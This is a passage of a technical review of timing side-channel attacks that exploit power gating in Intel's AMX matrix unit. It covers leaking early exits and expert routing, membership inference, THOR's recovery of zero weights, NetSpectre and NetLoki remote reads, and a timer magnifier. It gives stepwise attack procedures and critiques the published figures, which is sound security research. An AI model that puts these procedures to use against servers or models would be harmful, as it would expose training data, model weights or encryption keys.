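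The type of layer skipped probably matters more than the number skipped. According to slides by Kalyanapu and colleagues, the network consists of a convolution, a pooling step, a simple function called ReLU, a fully connected layer, another ReLU and a final fully connected layer. Pooling and ReLU involve no matrix multiplication. If the exits follow this order, skipping three or four layers removes both fully connected layers, while skipping one or two removes only the last. This would explain why the results are nearly perfect when three or four layers are skipped and clearly worse when fewer are.

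Kalyanapu and colleagues also built a 24-layer transformer that can exit after layer 12. The attack identified every exit without error. This agrees with the expert-routing results, in which a gap of eight layers was enough.

An observer who detects an exit learns one bit about the model's confidence score, which is that it was above the threshold. Companies often withhold this score and return only the model's answer, partly to make membership inference harder, but timing can still leak that bit if the network's use of the matrix unit depends on the score.

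### Why empty padding fails

Padding is an established defence against attacks that time a model's reply. After an early exit, the program runs empty instructions until a full run would have finished, so exiting early doesn't change when the reply arrives.

The trouble is that empty instructions don't use the matrix unit, so it loses power while they run. Suppose that a full run takes time T and multiplies matrices until the end, while an early exit stops multiplying at time e. The observer probes a short time d after the run ends. With w(τ) again standing for the wake-up delay after an idle time τ, the probe takes the following times, in cycles:

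$$T_{full} = 50 + w(d)$$

$$T_{exit} = 50 + w(T - e + d)$$

The padding lasts for T − e, the time the model saved by stopping early, so hiding a larger saving from someone timing the reply leaves the matrix unit idle for longer. Even brief padding can leave a trace, since the unit seems to take its first step down in power after about a microsecond or less.

Padding with real matrix multiplications should work better because it keeps the unit warm. Kalyanapu and colleagues suggest that compilers could insert such instructions, which would use extra energy. Running every expert on every input would also hide the router's choice if every input led to the same matrix instructions at the same times, because the unit would go through the same states whichever expert's answer the model kept. Constant-time execution is meant to keep the timing from depending on the choice. Kalyanapu and colleagues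 argue that the choice would still leak because the first matrix instruction would find the unit cold, but this isn't convincing, since the resulting delay would be the same for every choice.

### Finding the zeros among a model's weights

The attacks described so far reveal whether a model used the matrix unit. THOR, an attack by Dizani and colleagues, targets the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. It relies on multiplication time, which also depends on how many of the numbers are zero.

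Dizani and colleagues timed batches of 1,000 multiplications. A batch took 54,005 cycles on average when none of the numbers were zero, 45,953 when half were, and 38,747 when all were. They suspect that the unit skips some of the work for zeros to save time and power.

The researchers could measure this effect clearly only when the unit was cold. The first multiplication in a batch of 1,000 wakes the unit, but the time the unit takes to reach full clock speed also depends on the numbers being multiplied, so the difference may build up mostly during that period.

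THOR doesn't need a program on the model's core. The attacker's program can run elsewhere on the same server, sending inputs to the model and timing the replies. The target was a network with a single layer and 64 hidden weights, one for each number in the input. The attack takes advantage of a simple asymmetry:

- If a weight is not zero, changing its input from zero to another number makes the multiplication slower.
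- If a weight is zero, changing its input makes no difference.

One change is too small to measure reliably, so the attacker changes many inputs at once and keeps score:

1. Time an input of all zeros and an input with no zeros, and use the difference to set a threshold.
2. Generate a random pattern of zeros and non-zeros, along with its inverse, in which every zero becomes a non-zero and vice versa.
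3. Time both patterns. If the difference exceeds the threshold, keep the slower one. Otherwise, discard both.
4. For each position in the slower pattern, add a point to that position's "non-zero" score if the input there was non-zero, or to its "zero" score if it was zero.
5. After many rounds, divide each position's non-zero score by its zero score. A ratio near 1 suggests that the weight is zero, and a ratio well above 1 suggests that it isn't.

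For example, suppose only the second of four weights is zero. The attacker tries a pattern with non-zeros in the first three positions, and its inverse, which has a non-zero only in the fourth. The first pattern activates two non-zero weights and the inverse activates one, so the first is slower. Positions one, two and three each get a non-zero point. The point for position two is wrong, but over many rounds that position will get about as many zero points, because its input doesn't affect which pattern is slower. The other positions will get more non-zero points than zero points.

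A short calculation shows how this signal weakens as the number of weights grows. Ignore noise and the threshold, and suppose that an odd number m of the weights are non-zero. One of these weights decides which pattern is slower only if the other m − 1 split evenly between the two patterns. The chance of that is

$$q = \binom{m-1}{(m-1)/2} \Big/ 2^{\,m-1}$$

and the ratio for a non-zero weight approaches (1 + q) / (1 − q). With three non-zero weights, q is 0.5 and the ratio is 3. With 33, q is only 0.14 and the ratio is about 1.3. The attacker then needs many more rounds to distinguish it from 1. Discarding close pairs helps, because the remaining patterns contain more information about the weights.

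Dizani and colleagues report a success rate of 60% after 5 minutes and 100% after 50 minutes. If that rate is the share of weights classified correctly, and about half the weights were zero, 60% is only slightly better than guessing. The full attack recovers 64 bits in 50 minutes, or 76.8 bits per hour, about seven times the rate they give for Hertzbleed. The attack worked on all the server settings they tested, including the Lenovo firmware that removes the two deepest cold states.

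This is still far from stealing a model. THOR shows which weights are zero but not the values of the others. At the same rate, a single matrix of 256 × 256 weights would take about 36 days. Deeper networks would also be harder to attack, because the attacker directly controls only the input to the first layer. The inputs to later layers depend on weights the attacker doesn't know, so the patterns of zeros would be hard to arrange. Dizani and colleagues suggest that knowing the zeros could help an attacker design inputs that make the model fail, but they did not test this.

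### Code patterns in common AI libraries

To find other possible leaks, Kalyanapu and colleagues searched widely used AI libraries for places where a condition determines whether the program multiplies matrices. They list 20 examples, which fall into three classes.

| Class | Entries | Examples | What an observer might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing that depends on the input | 9 | Mixture-of-experts code in Hugging Face, TensorFlow and DeepSpeed | Which expert or branch ran |
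| Confidence and early exit | 5 | BranchyNet, MSDNet, SkipNet | How confident the model was, or which layers it skipped |
| Session and configuration | 6 | Prompt caching in LLaMA, number formats in llama.cpp | Whether the model reused earlier work, or how the operator set it up |

Kalyanapu and colleagues identified most of these patterns by reading code and did not report attacks on them. They say they built demonstrations for selected patterns, but all the model attacks in their results table use their own small networks with unequal experts or early exits. They report no success rate for any pattern in the session and configuration class. In the 2026 article, they call the presence of a pattern "necessary, not sufficient" for an attack. The program must also run on AMX, use a number format that AMX supports, and leave the unit idle long enough to lose power.

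Some of the entries look plausible because the condition switches the matrix unit fully on or off. The library ggml uses AMX only when it processes more than one input at a time, so a cold unit could reveal that the batch contained a single input. In llama.cpp, AMX can run a model stored as 8-bit integers but not one stored as 32-bit numbers. An observer could use this to learn which format the operator chose, although the format reveals nothing about a user's input.

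Other entries on the list are weaker. Mixtral is included even though its experts are equal. Prompt caching is also included. It stores a model's intermediate results for a text and reuses them if the same text comes up again. This saves matrix work, but the model still has to multiply matrices for each new token, so the unit would be busy for a shorter time instead of staying cold. LangChain and OpenAI's function-calling interface are even more doubtful entries. They connect programs to models that often run on another company's servers, in which case an observer on the program's own machine would see none of the model's matrix work.

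## Can the delays show that a record was in the training data?

Kalyanapu and colleagues used probes of the matrix unit to guess whether individual sentences were in a small model's training set. They were right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Membership inference tests whether an exact record that the observer already holds, such as a medical scan, a private message or a manuscript, was in the training data. The result can matter even if none of the record's contents leak. Kalyanapu and colleagues point out that it could show that a company broke a confidentiality agreement or trained on work it had no right to use.

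The attack infers membership from a delay in four steps:

1. The model is more confident about its training records than about new ones.
2. Higher confidence sends a record along a shorter path through the model.
3. The shorter path uses the matrix unit less.
4. Less use leaves the unit colder, so a probe takes longer.

### From a training record to a slow probe

Training adjusts a model's weights so that it does better on the training records. A model with many weights and few records can memorise individual records (overfitting), which makes it much more confident about them than about similar new ones. The difference is smaller if the training set is large and the model sees each record only once. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran a strong membership test on a language model with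 44 million parameters. The test reached an AUC of 0.62 when the model had trained once on the full training set, and 0.744 when it had trained twice on half the data, which is the same total amount of training.

An early-exit model uses its confidence to decide when to stop computing. In *Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) found that training records tend to exit early and new records late. But an early exit only shows that the model was confident, which can happen for reasons other than training. In *Timing Channels in Adaptive Neural Networks*, Akinsanya and Brennan (2024) ran photographs of skin moles through an early-exit network and found that fast answers were much more likely to be for benign moles. A membership test based on exits could therefore mistake a new photograph of a benign mole for a training record.

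Early exits can also make a model harder to attack. Li and colleagues tried a standard membership test, based on the model's confidence scores, on an image classifier. It succeeded 71% of the time on the ordinary version and 54% on versions with early exits. They attribute the drop to less overfitting. Telling the attacker which exit each input took reversed part of the drop. On another classifier, this raised the success rate from 68% to 77%, but that attacker also had information from the model's answers.

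In a mixture of experts, the router chooses which expert processes a record, and the model's confidence doesn't directly affect that choice. The attack therefore works only if training records go to the smaller expert more often than new records do.

Several groups have shown that timing reveals the path an input takes through a model. Li and colleagues identified the exit almost perfectly from the time a model took to answer, averaged over ten runs. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing the Exit*, report over 99% accuracy. A probe of the matrix unit works only if the skipped layers would have used that unit. The inference is also harder if the server processes several inputs together, because the unit keeps working on the others after one exits. Akinsanya and Brennan assume a server that handles each query separately.

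Another program on the core can warm the unit and hide an early exit. The direction of the signal can also vary. One diagram in the 2026 article by Kalyanapu and colleagues shows the unit cold after an early exit, and another shows it warm. Both are possible, since the unit would be warm if probed right after an exit, but cold if probed after a stretch of empty padding. An observer would first have to calibrate the attack on the particular server.

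A short calculation shows how errors in these steps combine. Let a be the share of training records that exit early and b the share of new records that do. Let r be the share of early exits that the probe flags, and s the share of full runs that it flags by mistake. If membership affects the probe only through the path, then

$$TPR = a\,r + (1-a)\,s \qquad FPR = b\,r + (1-b)\,s$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates for membership. Subtracting one from the other gives

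$$TPR - FPR = (a-b)(r-s)$$

This difference is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect test. Even a perfect probe, with r = 1 and s = 0, can't exceed a − b. If training records exit early only slightly more often than new ones, the test will be only slightly better than guessing, however precise the timing.

### The 81% result

According to the conference paper, the model was a 24-layer early-exit transformer, the same design in which the attack detected every exit without error. Kalyanapu and colleagues report in their slides that it used the same data as their mixture-of-experts model, 784 English sentences for training and 300 for testing. The attack flagged 78% of the training sentences and 16% of the others. The 81% accuracy is the average of the two success rates, 78% and 84%, so both groups count equally.

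If both results come from the same model, 78% of training sentences (a) and 16% of new sentences (b) exited early. Every mistake would then have come from a training sentence that did not exit early or a new sentence that did, and none from the hardware measurement.

The model was also unusually easy to attack, because it was large for its training set. Each layer has four attention matrices of 256 × 256 weights and two more of the same size in its feed-forward part:

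$$24 \times (4 \times 256^2 + 2 \times 256^2) = 9{,}437{,}184$$

The layers therefore hold about 9.4 million parameters. If the training sentences averaged 20 words, the training set had about 16,000 words. The layers would then have roughly 600 parameters per word, which is enough for the model to memorise its data easily.

Hayes and colleagues tested a model of similar size, with 10 million parameters, but trained it on about 20 tokens per parameter and showed it each text once. Their attack reached an AUC of 0.592. The matrix-unit attack's AUC is 0.81, because the AUC of a test with only yes-or-no results is the average of its two success rates. The experiments also differ in other ways, but most of the gap probably comes from the tiny training set in the matrix-unit experiment.

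The choice of test sentences could also have inflated the result. Hayes and colleagues warn that some earlier studies compared old training texts with newer ones, so a test could succeed by recognising when a text was written. Kalyanapu and colleagues describe both their sets only as English sentences and don't report checking for differences like this.

### Conflicting descriptions of the experiment

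The 2025 paper and the project page by Kalyanapu and colleagues both attribute the 81% to an early-exit transformer. The 2026 article gives the same figures for a mixture of two experts, in which training sentences "route disproportionately to the small expert", but doesn't report how often this happens. The early-exit version is better supported, because the published code includes a membership attack on an early-exit transformer and lists none on a mixture of experts.

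The article's results table also labels the model "Billion-param LLM", which can't be right for 24 layers of width 256. The model's embedding table stores 256 numbers for each vocabulary entry, so a vocabulary of 30,000 entries would add only 7.7 million parameters, and reaching a billion would take nearly 4 million entries. Counting both experts still leaves the total far below a billion, since together they have at most 46 layers, or about 18 million parameters.

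Both the article and the abstract of the conference paper also claim that the attack infers membership with 99% accuracy on the small image-recognition network. But the paper's results section gives only the 99.72% success rate for detecting early exits in that network, and none for inferring membership. The attack could infer membership this well only if nearly all training images exited early and nearly all new ones didn't. This is unlikely for MNIST, because a network that has learned to read handwritten digits is usually confident about new ones too, so the 99% probably refers to detecting early exits.

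### How much a flag tells an observer

The 81% doesn't mean that a flagged record has an 81% chance of being in the training data. That chance also depends on the base rate, the share of all the tested records that are members. Writing π for the base rate,

$$P(\text{member} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{TPR \times \pi}{TPR \times \pi + FPR \times (1-\pi)}$$

At a base rate of 50%, this gives 0.39 / (0.39 + 0.08), or 83%. At 1%, it gives 0.0078 / (0.0078 + 0.1584), or 4.7%. The table shows the expected results of testing 10,000 records at the published error rates.

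| Base rate | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Chance that a flagged record is a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,900 | 800 | 83% |
| 10% | 780 | 1,440 | 35% |
| 1% | 78 | 1,584 | 4.7% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |

If 1% of the records tested were in the training data, the observer would wrongly flag about 20 records for every correct one. A flag still makes it more likely that a record was in the training data, but on its own it would be poor grounds for accusing a company.

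This formula also gives a test's precision. Kalyanapu and colleagues list a precision of 0.89 for the membership attack, but the published error rates give 0.83 if half the tested sentences were in the training data, and 0.93 if 784 were and 300 were not. A precision of 0.89 would require about 62% of the tested sentences to be from the training data, and none of the accounts describes such a split.

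Because false alarms matter more when members are rare, researchers usually judge membership tests by how many members they find at a very low false positive rate, often 1% or 0.1%. A test that finds only 5% of members but wrongly flags just 0.1% of non-members is about 52% accurate on an even split, barely better than guessing. But if 1% of records are members, a record it flags has a 34% chance of being a member, about seven times the chance for the matrix-unit attack.

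Kalyanapu and colleagues report no result at such a low false positive rate, and 300 test sentences are too few to measure one well. At a rate of 1%, the attack would wrongly flag three of them, and at 0.1%, less than one on average. In tests based on confidence scores, an observer can lower the false positive rate by requiring a higher score before flagging a record. But a model with one early exit gives the observer only one bit per query, so there is no threshold to raise. An observer might get more information by submitting slightly altered versions of a record and counting how many exit early, but Kalyanapu and colleagues did not test this.

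The attack could be more useful for a group of records than for a single record. Suppose a publisher knows that a company trained on either all of its 20 articles or none of them. At the published rates, the attack would flag about 16 articles in the first case and about three in the second. This would work only if the errors were largely independent and the publisher knew how often the model exits early on similar articles that were not in its training data.

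### Membership tests on large language models

The most thorough test of language models so far suggests that membership is hard to detect after ordinary pretraining. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models, with up to a billion parameters, to learn how a model's predictions change when a text is in its training set. When they attacked models trained on each text once, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every size and was 0.553 for the largest model. The attack used how well the model predicted each text, which is far more detailed information than a single exit.

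Records are easier to detect if they were used in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller collection. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model's predictions with those of a reference model over short stretches of text. On one dataset, this method found 19.8% of the training records at a false positive rate of 1%, about twice as many as the next best method. On another, it found 2.6% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

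Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Routing Reveals Membership*, also studied whether expert choices reveal membership. They got much higher rates by combining many tests and fine-tuning their own models for comparison. Their attacker sees the model's output probabilities and a log of its routing, summarised as the average probability that the router gave each expert in each layer. For a model fine-tuned on scientific papers, the attacker identified 87% of members from the outputs alone and 95% with the routing log added, both at a false positive rate of 1%. Across three models and three kinds of text, adding the log raised the identification rate by 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points.

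The routing log still helped when Tan and colleagues kept the router's weights fixed during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changed the internal representations that the router receives, so the router's choices carried information about the training data.

This supports the idea that training affects routing. But the matrix-unit attack would also need training records to go to smaller experts, or to fewer experts, and Tan and colleagues did not test this. Kalyanapu and colleagues haven't shown that wake-up delays reveal whether a record was in a large language model's training data.

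### Do existing defences help?

Kalyanapu and colleagues argue that hiding a model's confidence scores, rounding them or adding noise to them doesn't help, because the observer never looks at the scores. That is correct for an early-exit model, which compares its true confidence with the threshold before the service hides or changes anything. Hiding the scores was never a complete defence, though. Li and colleagues also tested attacks that use only the model's answers and measure how much an input has to change before the answer changes.

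Kalyanapu and colleagues go further and say that differential privacy doesn't help. Co-author Samira Mirbagher Ajorpaz says in NC State's *Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data* that the attack "bypasses all existing defenses designed for AI inference attacks", but this is wrong in principle for differential privacy in training.

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of a computation. In training, the usual method caps each record's influence on every update to the weights and then adds random noise. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

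$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Here a smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. The formula applies to the trained model, including its weights. Everything the model later does with an input follows from those weights, so the limit also covers its confidence, its exits and its use of the matrix unit. Such training therefore limits a record's effect on the weights, and through them the confidence gap that the attack relies on. This contradicts the 2026 article's argument that the training only limits a record's effect on the model's outputs, which the attack doesn't use.

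For any membership test on the model, the guarantee implies

$$TPR \le e^{\varepsilon} \times FPR + \delta$$

With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, a test that flags 16% of non-members can flag at most 43% of members. The published rate of 78% would require an ε of at least about 1.6, the natural logarithm of 0.78 / 0.16.

The claim has more merit if the protection is weak. With ε = 8, the factor e^ε is almost 3,000, so the formula does not rule out even a near-perfect attack. The noise might still reduce the confidence gap in practice, but Kalyanapu and colleagues report no attack on a model trained this way. Their argument also holds for methods that add noise only to the model's outputs, because these leave the exits unchanged.

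A company that relies on differential privacy would have to apply it to everything it trains or tunes on private data, including the router and any exit thresholds. The protection also weakens when the same passage appears in several training records. With ten such records, the limit for the passage as a whole uses 10ε instead of ε, so even ε = 1 guarantees little protection.

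## Can the delays be read over a network or with a coarse clock?

A remote attacker can only time the server's replies, and network traffic can shift their arrival times by many microseconds. The attacker can detect a wake-up delay only if it is large enough to stand out from that variation, or if they can repeat the measurement many times.

### NetSpectre

In *NetSpectre*, Schwarz, Lipp and colleagues (2018) sent data over a network using a delay in a different part of the processor, Intel's older AVX2 unit for arithmetic on rows of numbers. Half of this unit powers down when idle. On a laptop processor, a simple AVX2 instruction took 210 cycles on average if the whole unit was on and 576 if half of it had been off. The delay first appeared after about 0.5 milliseconds without use and reached its full size after about 1 millisecond.

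The attack reads a server's memory, which may contain passwords or encryption keys. It relies on speculative execution, in which the processor saves time by predicting the outcome of a condition and continuing before the outcome is known. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results, but any unit it powered up in the meantime stays on.

Suppose that code on the server looks up position x in a list and runs an AVX2 instruction if the number stored there is larger than y, and that anyone sending a request can choose x and y. The attack then has four steps:

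1. Send several requests with valid positions, so that the processor predicts that the next position will be valid too.
2. Wait at least 1 millisecond for the unit to power down.
3. Send a position outside the list, where the secret is stored. The processor speculatively reads the secret and runs the AVX2 instruction only if the secret is larger than y.
4. Send a request that always uses AVX2, and time the reply. A fast reply means that the unit was already on, so the secret is larger than y.

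In each round, the attacker learns the answer to one yes-or-no question, and eight questions are enough to find a byte. If the byte is 100, the attacker asks whether it is larger than 127 (no), then 63 (yes), then 95 (yes), and keeps halving the range. Because of network noise, the attacker has to repeat each question many times.

Schwarz and colleagues used AVX2 delays to read 60 bits per hour over a local network and about 3 per hour between two virtual machines in Google's cloud. Using the cache instead, they read 15 bits per hour on the local network. Resetting the cache required downloading a file of about 590 kilobytes from the server, whereas resetting AVX2 required only a short wait.

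The researchers put the vulnerable code on the server themselves. In its later conference version, *NetSpectre* says that such code exists in real software but that finding it is an open problem.

### Is the AVX2 delay really power gating?

*IChannels* (Haj-Yahya, Orosa and colleagues, 2021) found that most of the delay comes from raising the core's voltage, which heavy AVX2 instructions require. The core runs at about a quarter of its normal speed for the 12 to 15 microseconds this takes. Powering up the AVX2 unit, to which Schwarz and colleagues attributed the delay, takes only 8 to 15 nanoseconds, or about 0.1% of that period. An older Intel processor that doesn't power gate its AVX2 unit slows down in the same way.

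That finding is a reason for caution about AMX, whose delays of up to 10 microseconds are also much longer than a power gate usually needs. But the AVX2 explanation doesn't apply directly, because running at a quarter of normal speed would stretch a 50-cycle multiplication to about 200 cycles, not 20,000. The matrix unit might still have to wait for a voltage change before it can start.

### NetLoki

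Kalyanapu and colleagues built NetLoki, an AMX version of the attack. It follows the same steps but uses a matrix multiplication instead of the AVX2 instruction and leaves the AMX unit idle for about 20 milliseconds, long enough for it to reach the coldest of its five states. The attacker's desktop computer was one Ethernet hop from the server, on a working network that carried tens of terabytes a day. NetLoki read one bit every 15 seconds.

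At that rate, leaking a 128-bit encryption key would take 32 minutes. But NetLoki also requires the victim's software to already contain suitable code, and Kalyanapu and colleagues say that nobody had found any in real software. They suggest that a tampered copy of a library such as PyTorch could supply it. An attacker who can tamper with the server's software often has easier ways to steal data, so this method would mainly matter on a server that blocks ordinary outgoing messages.

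The attack also needs the matrix unit to stay idle during each rest. If other requests that use it reach the core at random, at an average of r per second, the chance of an undisturbed rest is

$$P(\text{idle for 20 ms}) = e^{-0.02\,r}$$

The chance that the unit rests long enough between requests is 37% at 50 requests per second and 2% at 200. An attacker could use shorter rests, but that would leave the unit in a milder cold state and make the delay smaller. The timed request must also run on the same core as the one before it, because each core has its own matrix unit. Both conditions are easier to meet on a quiet test server than on one busy running AI models.

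### How many readings does one bit take?

Let σ be the standard deviation of the reply times and Δ the gap between a fast reply and a slow one. If the attacker averages n replies, the standard deviation of the average is σ/√n. The attacker sets a threshold halfway between the two expected averages. To be right 99% of the time, that half-gap must be 2.33 times the standard deviation of the average:

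$$\frac{\Delta}{2} = 2.33\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx 21.6 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

This assumes the noise is roughly normal and independent from one reply to the next. Detecting a gap ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many readings. Kalyanapu and colleagues measured a standard deviation of about 30,000 cycles on their network, which gives the following numbers.

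| Source of the delay | Gap in cycles | Readings per bit |
|---|---|---|
| AMX, cold state 4 | 20,000 | About 50 |
| AMX, cold state 3 | 8,950 | About 240 |
| AMX, cold state 2 | 5,950 | About 550 |
| AMX, cold state 1 | 550 | About 64,000 |
| AVX-512 on a Xeon | 150 | About 870,000 |

Kalyanapu and colleagues report the 150-cycle gap for AVX-512, a wider successor to AVX2, on Xeon processors. Based on the table, software updates that remove the two deepest cold states would make a remote attacker take about 11 times as many readings, but each reading would need a shorter rest.

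Kalyanapu and colleagues report that NetSpectre needed 700,000 readings for 99% confidence and NetLoki needed 500. NetSpectre's figure is close to the calculation, but NetLoki's is ten times the calculated number. By the formula, 500 readings correspond to an average gap of only about 6,200 cycles. Perhaps the unit often reached only cold state 2, or the processor ran the matrix instruction speculatively in only about a third of the attempts. If either could be fixed, NetLoki might become several times faster. At one bit per 15 seconds, each of the 500 readings takes 30 milliseconds, including the 20-millisecond rest.

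Repetition works only if the attacker can make the server handle the same secret repeatedly. An attacker who only watches another user's traffic gets one reply per request. With a gap of 20,000 cycles and a standard deviation of 30,000, a guess from a single reply would be right about 63% of the time.

### How much better is NetLoki than NetSpectre?

Kalyanapu and colleagues give two very different figures for how much faster NetLoki is than an older attack. The NetLoki paper reports a 350-fold gain and the GATEBLEED paper a 70,000-fold gain. Both papers give the same speed for NetLoki but different speeds for the older attack.

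| Attack | Bits per hour | NetLoki's advantage | Time for a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetLoki | 240 | – | 32 minutes |
| NetSpectre, as first published | 60 | 4 times | About 2 hours |
| NetSpectre, in the NetLoki paper | 0.72 | About 350 times | About 7 days |
| AVX-512 version, in the GATEBLEED paper | 0.0036 | About 70,000 times | About 4 years |

The fourfold gain comes from comparing different networks and processors. The networks were about equally noisy, with a standard deviation of 15.6 microseconds for the one Schwarz and colleagues used and 15 microseconds (30,000 cycles) for the one used for NetLoki. But Schwarz and colleagues' processor had a larger gap, 366 cycles instead of 150, which would reduce the number of readings needed by a factor of six.

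On the same network, the calculation gives 50 AMX readings per bit with rests of 20 milliseconds, or 1 second in total, and 870,000 AVX readings per bit with rests of 1 millisecond, or 870 seconds. AMX should therefore be up to about 900 times faster, so a measured speedup of 350 times is plausible.

The 70,000-fold gain is hard to believe. It implies that the AVX-512 attack takes a million seconds per bit. That is more than a second for each of 870,000 readings, although the unit only has to be idle for about a millisecond. At that speed one byte would take three months, so the figure is probably an estimate.

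Kalyanapu and colleagues also compared the two attacks using 1,000 readings per bit. The AMX attack recovered the test byte and the AVX-512 attack failed. The failure was expected because, with a gap of 150 cycles, the average of 1,000 readings would give the wrong bit about 47% of the time. Schwarz and colleagues had used a million readings per bit on their local network. The comparison shows that a large delay is much easier to measure, but not that the older attack is impossible on a working network.

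### Over the internet

NetLoki crossed a single network hop. Longer routes add more noise, and the best evidence of its effect comes from general research on remote timing. The conference slides *Timeless Timing Attacks* (2021) list how many requests it took to detect a delay with 95% accuracy between a university network and Amazon's cloud. The researchers stopped at 100,000 requests.

| Delay | Server in the EU | Server in the US | Server in Asia |
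|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 333 | 4,492 | 7,386 |
| 20 microseconds | 2,926 | 16,820 | Not detected |
| 10 microseconds | 23,220 | Not detected | Not detected |
| 5 microseconds | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |

AMX's largest delay is 10 microseconds, the smallest this method could detect. Reading each bit would take 23,220 requests with a 20-millisecond rest before each request, or nearly 8 minutes. An attacker on another continent probably couldn't detect the delay.

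Newer methods avoid some or all of the network noise. In *Timeless Timing Attacks*, the paper behind the slides, Van Goethem, Pöpper and colleagues put two requests in one network packet, so that they reach the server together, and observe which one it finishes first. They detected a difference of 0.1 microseconds using about 40,000 pairs. They say NetSpectre could use the method in theory, though running two requests at once might disturb the hardware state it measures. The disturbance could be severe for AMX, because if both requests ran on the same core, the first to use the matrix unit would wake it for the other.

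In *Time and Time Again*, Vanderlinden, Van Goethem and Vanhoef (2026) measure delays with the server's own clock. Many servers put a timestamp on each packet they send. The difference between the timestamp on the packet confirming a request and the timestamp on the reply shows how long the server spent on the request, without any network noise. They detected timing differences 5 to 33 times smaller than with ordinary reply timing, and they estimate that 88% of the web servers they examined may be vulnerable to the method.

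These timestamps usually count in milliseconds, though newer versions of Linux can use microseconds. To detect smaller differences, Vanderlinden and colleagues send many requests at once, so that the server handles them in turn and the differences add up. This would not work well for a wake-up delay, because the first request wakes the matrix unit and only that request is delayed. An attacker could still average many separate requests, and on a server with microsecond timestamps a 10-microsecond delay would be easy to see. Nobody has reported trying this with AMX, but defenders can't rely on network noise to hide the delay permanently.

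### The magnifier

Some local attackers also lack a precise clock. Browsers, for example, round the time they give to web pages, often to 5 microseconds, to stop pages from measuring small differences in hardware timing. This defence is called timer coarsening. Fetching data from main memory instead of the cache takes about 200 cycles, or 0.1 microseconds, which is normally too short for such a clock to measure.

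Kalyanapu and colleagues found a way to enlarge small differences like this one with the matrix unit:

1. Run a matrix multiplication to warm the unit.
2. Wait until just before the unit is due to drop into a colder state.
3. Fetch the data whose location is in question.
4. Run a second matrix multiplication and time it.

If the data was in the cache, the second multiplication starts before the drop. Fetching the data from main memory takes an extra 200 cycles, which delays the multiplication until after the drop and makes it take about 11,000 cycles (5.5 microseconds) longer. That difference is large enough to measure with a clock that advances every 5 microseconds.

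The 11,000 cycles match the difference between cold states 3 and 4, which take 9,000 and 20,000 cycles. On a server with the updates that remove those states, the largest remaining step would be from 600 to 6,000 cycles, a difference of 2.7 microseconds. A clock with 5-microsecond resolution would register that difference only about half the time, so the attacker would have to repeat the test.

The magnifier doesn't currently threaten web users, because code in a browser can't run AMX instructions. Kalyanapu and colleagues expect browsers to give web pages access to AI hardware eventually. A program running directly on a server doesn't need the magnifier, since it can usually read the processor's precise clock.

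### Would coarser clocks hide the delay?

Rounding a clock to 10 microseconds would not hide the delays, although Kalyanapu and colleagues give that as the coarseness required. The clock would still advance at fixed moments, and a multiplication that takes 10 microseconds would almost always span one of them. A warm multiplication takes 0.025 microseconds and would span one only 0.25% of the time, so a single probe would nearly always be enough to distinguish the two.

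In general, if a probe takes time d and the clock advances every P, the chance that the attacker sees the clock change is

$$P(\text{change}) = \frac{d}{P} \qquad \text{for } d < P$$

With a clock that advances every millisecond, the chance that the reading changes during a probe is 1% for a unit in cold state 4 and 0.0025% for a warm one. Over 460 probes of a cold unit, an attacker has a 99% chance of seeing at least one change. With 20-millisecond rests between probes, that takes about 9 seconds. Coarsening the clock slows the attack, but blocks only attackers who can't repeat the measurement.

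It would do nothing against NetLoki, because a remote attacker times the replies with their own clock.

### Timing a whole model's reply

The largest timing difference Kalyanapu and colleagues report is 500,000 cycles, or 250 microseconds, between a transformer's complete runs on records from its training data and its complete runs on new records. They attribute the difference to wake-up delays adding up over many matrix instructions, and say it makes remote membership inference possible.

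Wake-up delays are unlikely to be the main cause of a 500,000-cycle difference. That would require 25 wake-ups from cold state 4, and the unit needs up to 20 milliseconds of rest before each one. If this is the early-exit transformer, which can stop after 12 of its 24 layers, a simpler explanation is that the model answers sooner because it computes less. Each layer has about 393,000 weights in its matrices, so the 12 skipped layers would need about 94 million multiply-and-add operations for a 20-word sentence, counting each word as one token. At AMX's peak rate of 1,024 per cycle, that takes 92,000 cycles. Small matrices rarely reach the peak rate, and the layers also do other work, so skipping them could easily save 500,000 cycles. Earlier timing attacks on early-exit models use the same effect and don't involve power gating.

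For a remote user, the size of a delay matters more than its cause. On the network that Kalyanapu and colleagues used, a gap of 500,000 cycles is almost 17 times the standard deviation, so one reply would be enough to tell an early exit from a full run. Even someone watching another user's traffic could tell them apart. Over the internet, scaling down the number of requests needed to detect a 50-microsecond delay suggests that it would take about 13 requests to a server in the EU and 300 to one in Asia.

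These estimates assume that the server's own response time is steady. In practice, it varies because a request may wait in a queue or share a batch with others, and longer inputs take longer to process. An early exit is also only a rough guide to membership. Kalyanapu and colleagues report no success rate for a remote membership attack.

Padding early answers with empty instructions would hide the 250-microsecond difference but leave the matrix unit idle, and a remote user could try to detect that idle period with a second request. The user would send it when the unit would have dropped into a colder state if the model had exited early, but not if it had run all its layers. This attack would combine the magnifier with NetLoki's way of reading the result, and it would need many repetitions. Kalyanapu and colleagues did not test it.

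## Do other accelerators leak through power gating?

Kalyanapu and colleagues (2026) leave open whether other accelerators inside processor cores have a leak like the one in AMX. No published timing attack on GPUs or TPU-style chips appears to use power gating, but the designs of these chips give some idea of which ones could leak.

### What a leak requires

The attack on AMX depends on four conditions:

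1. The chip switches the unit off automatically, according to how recently programs used it.
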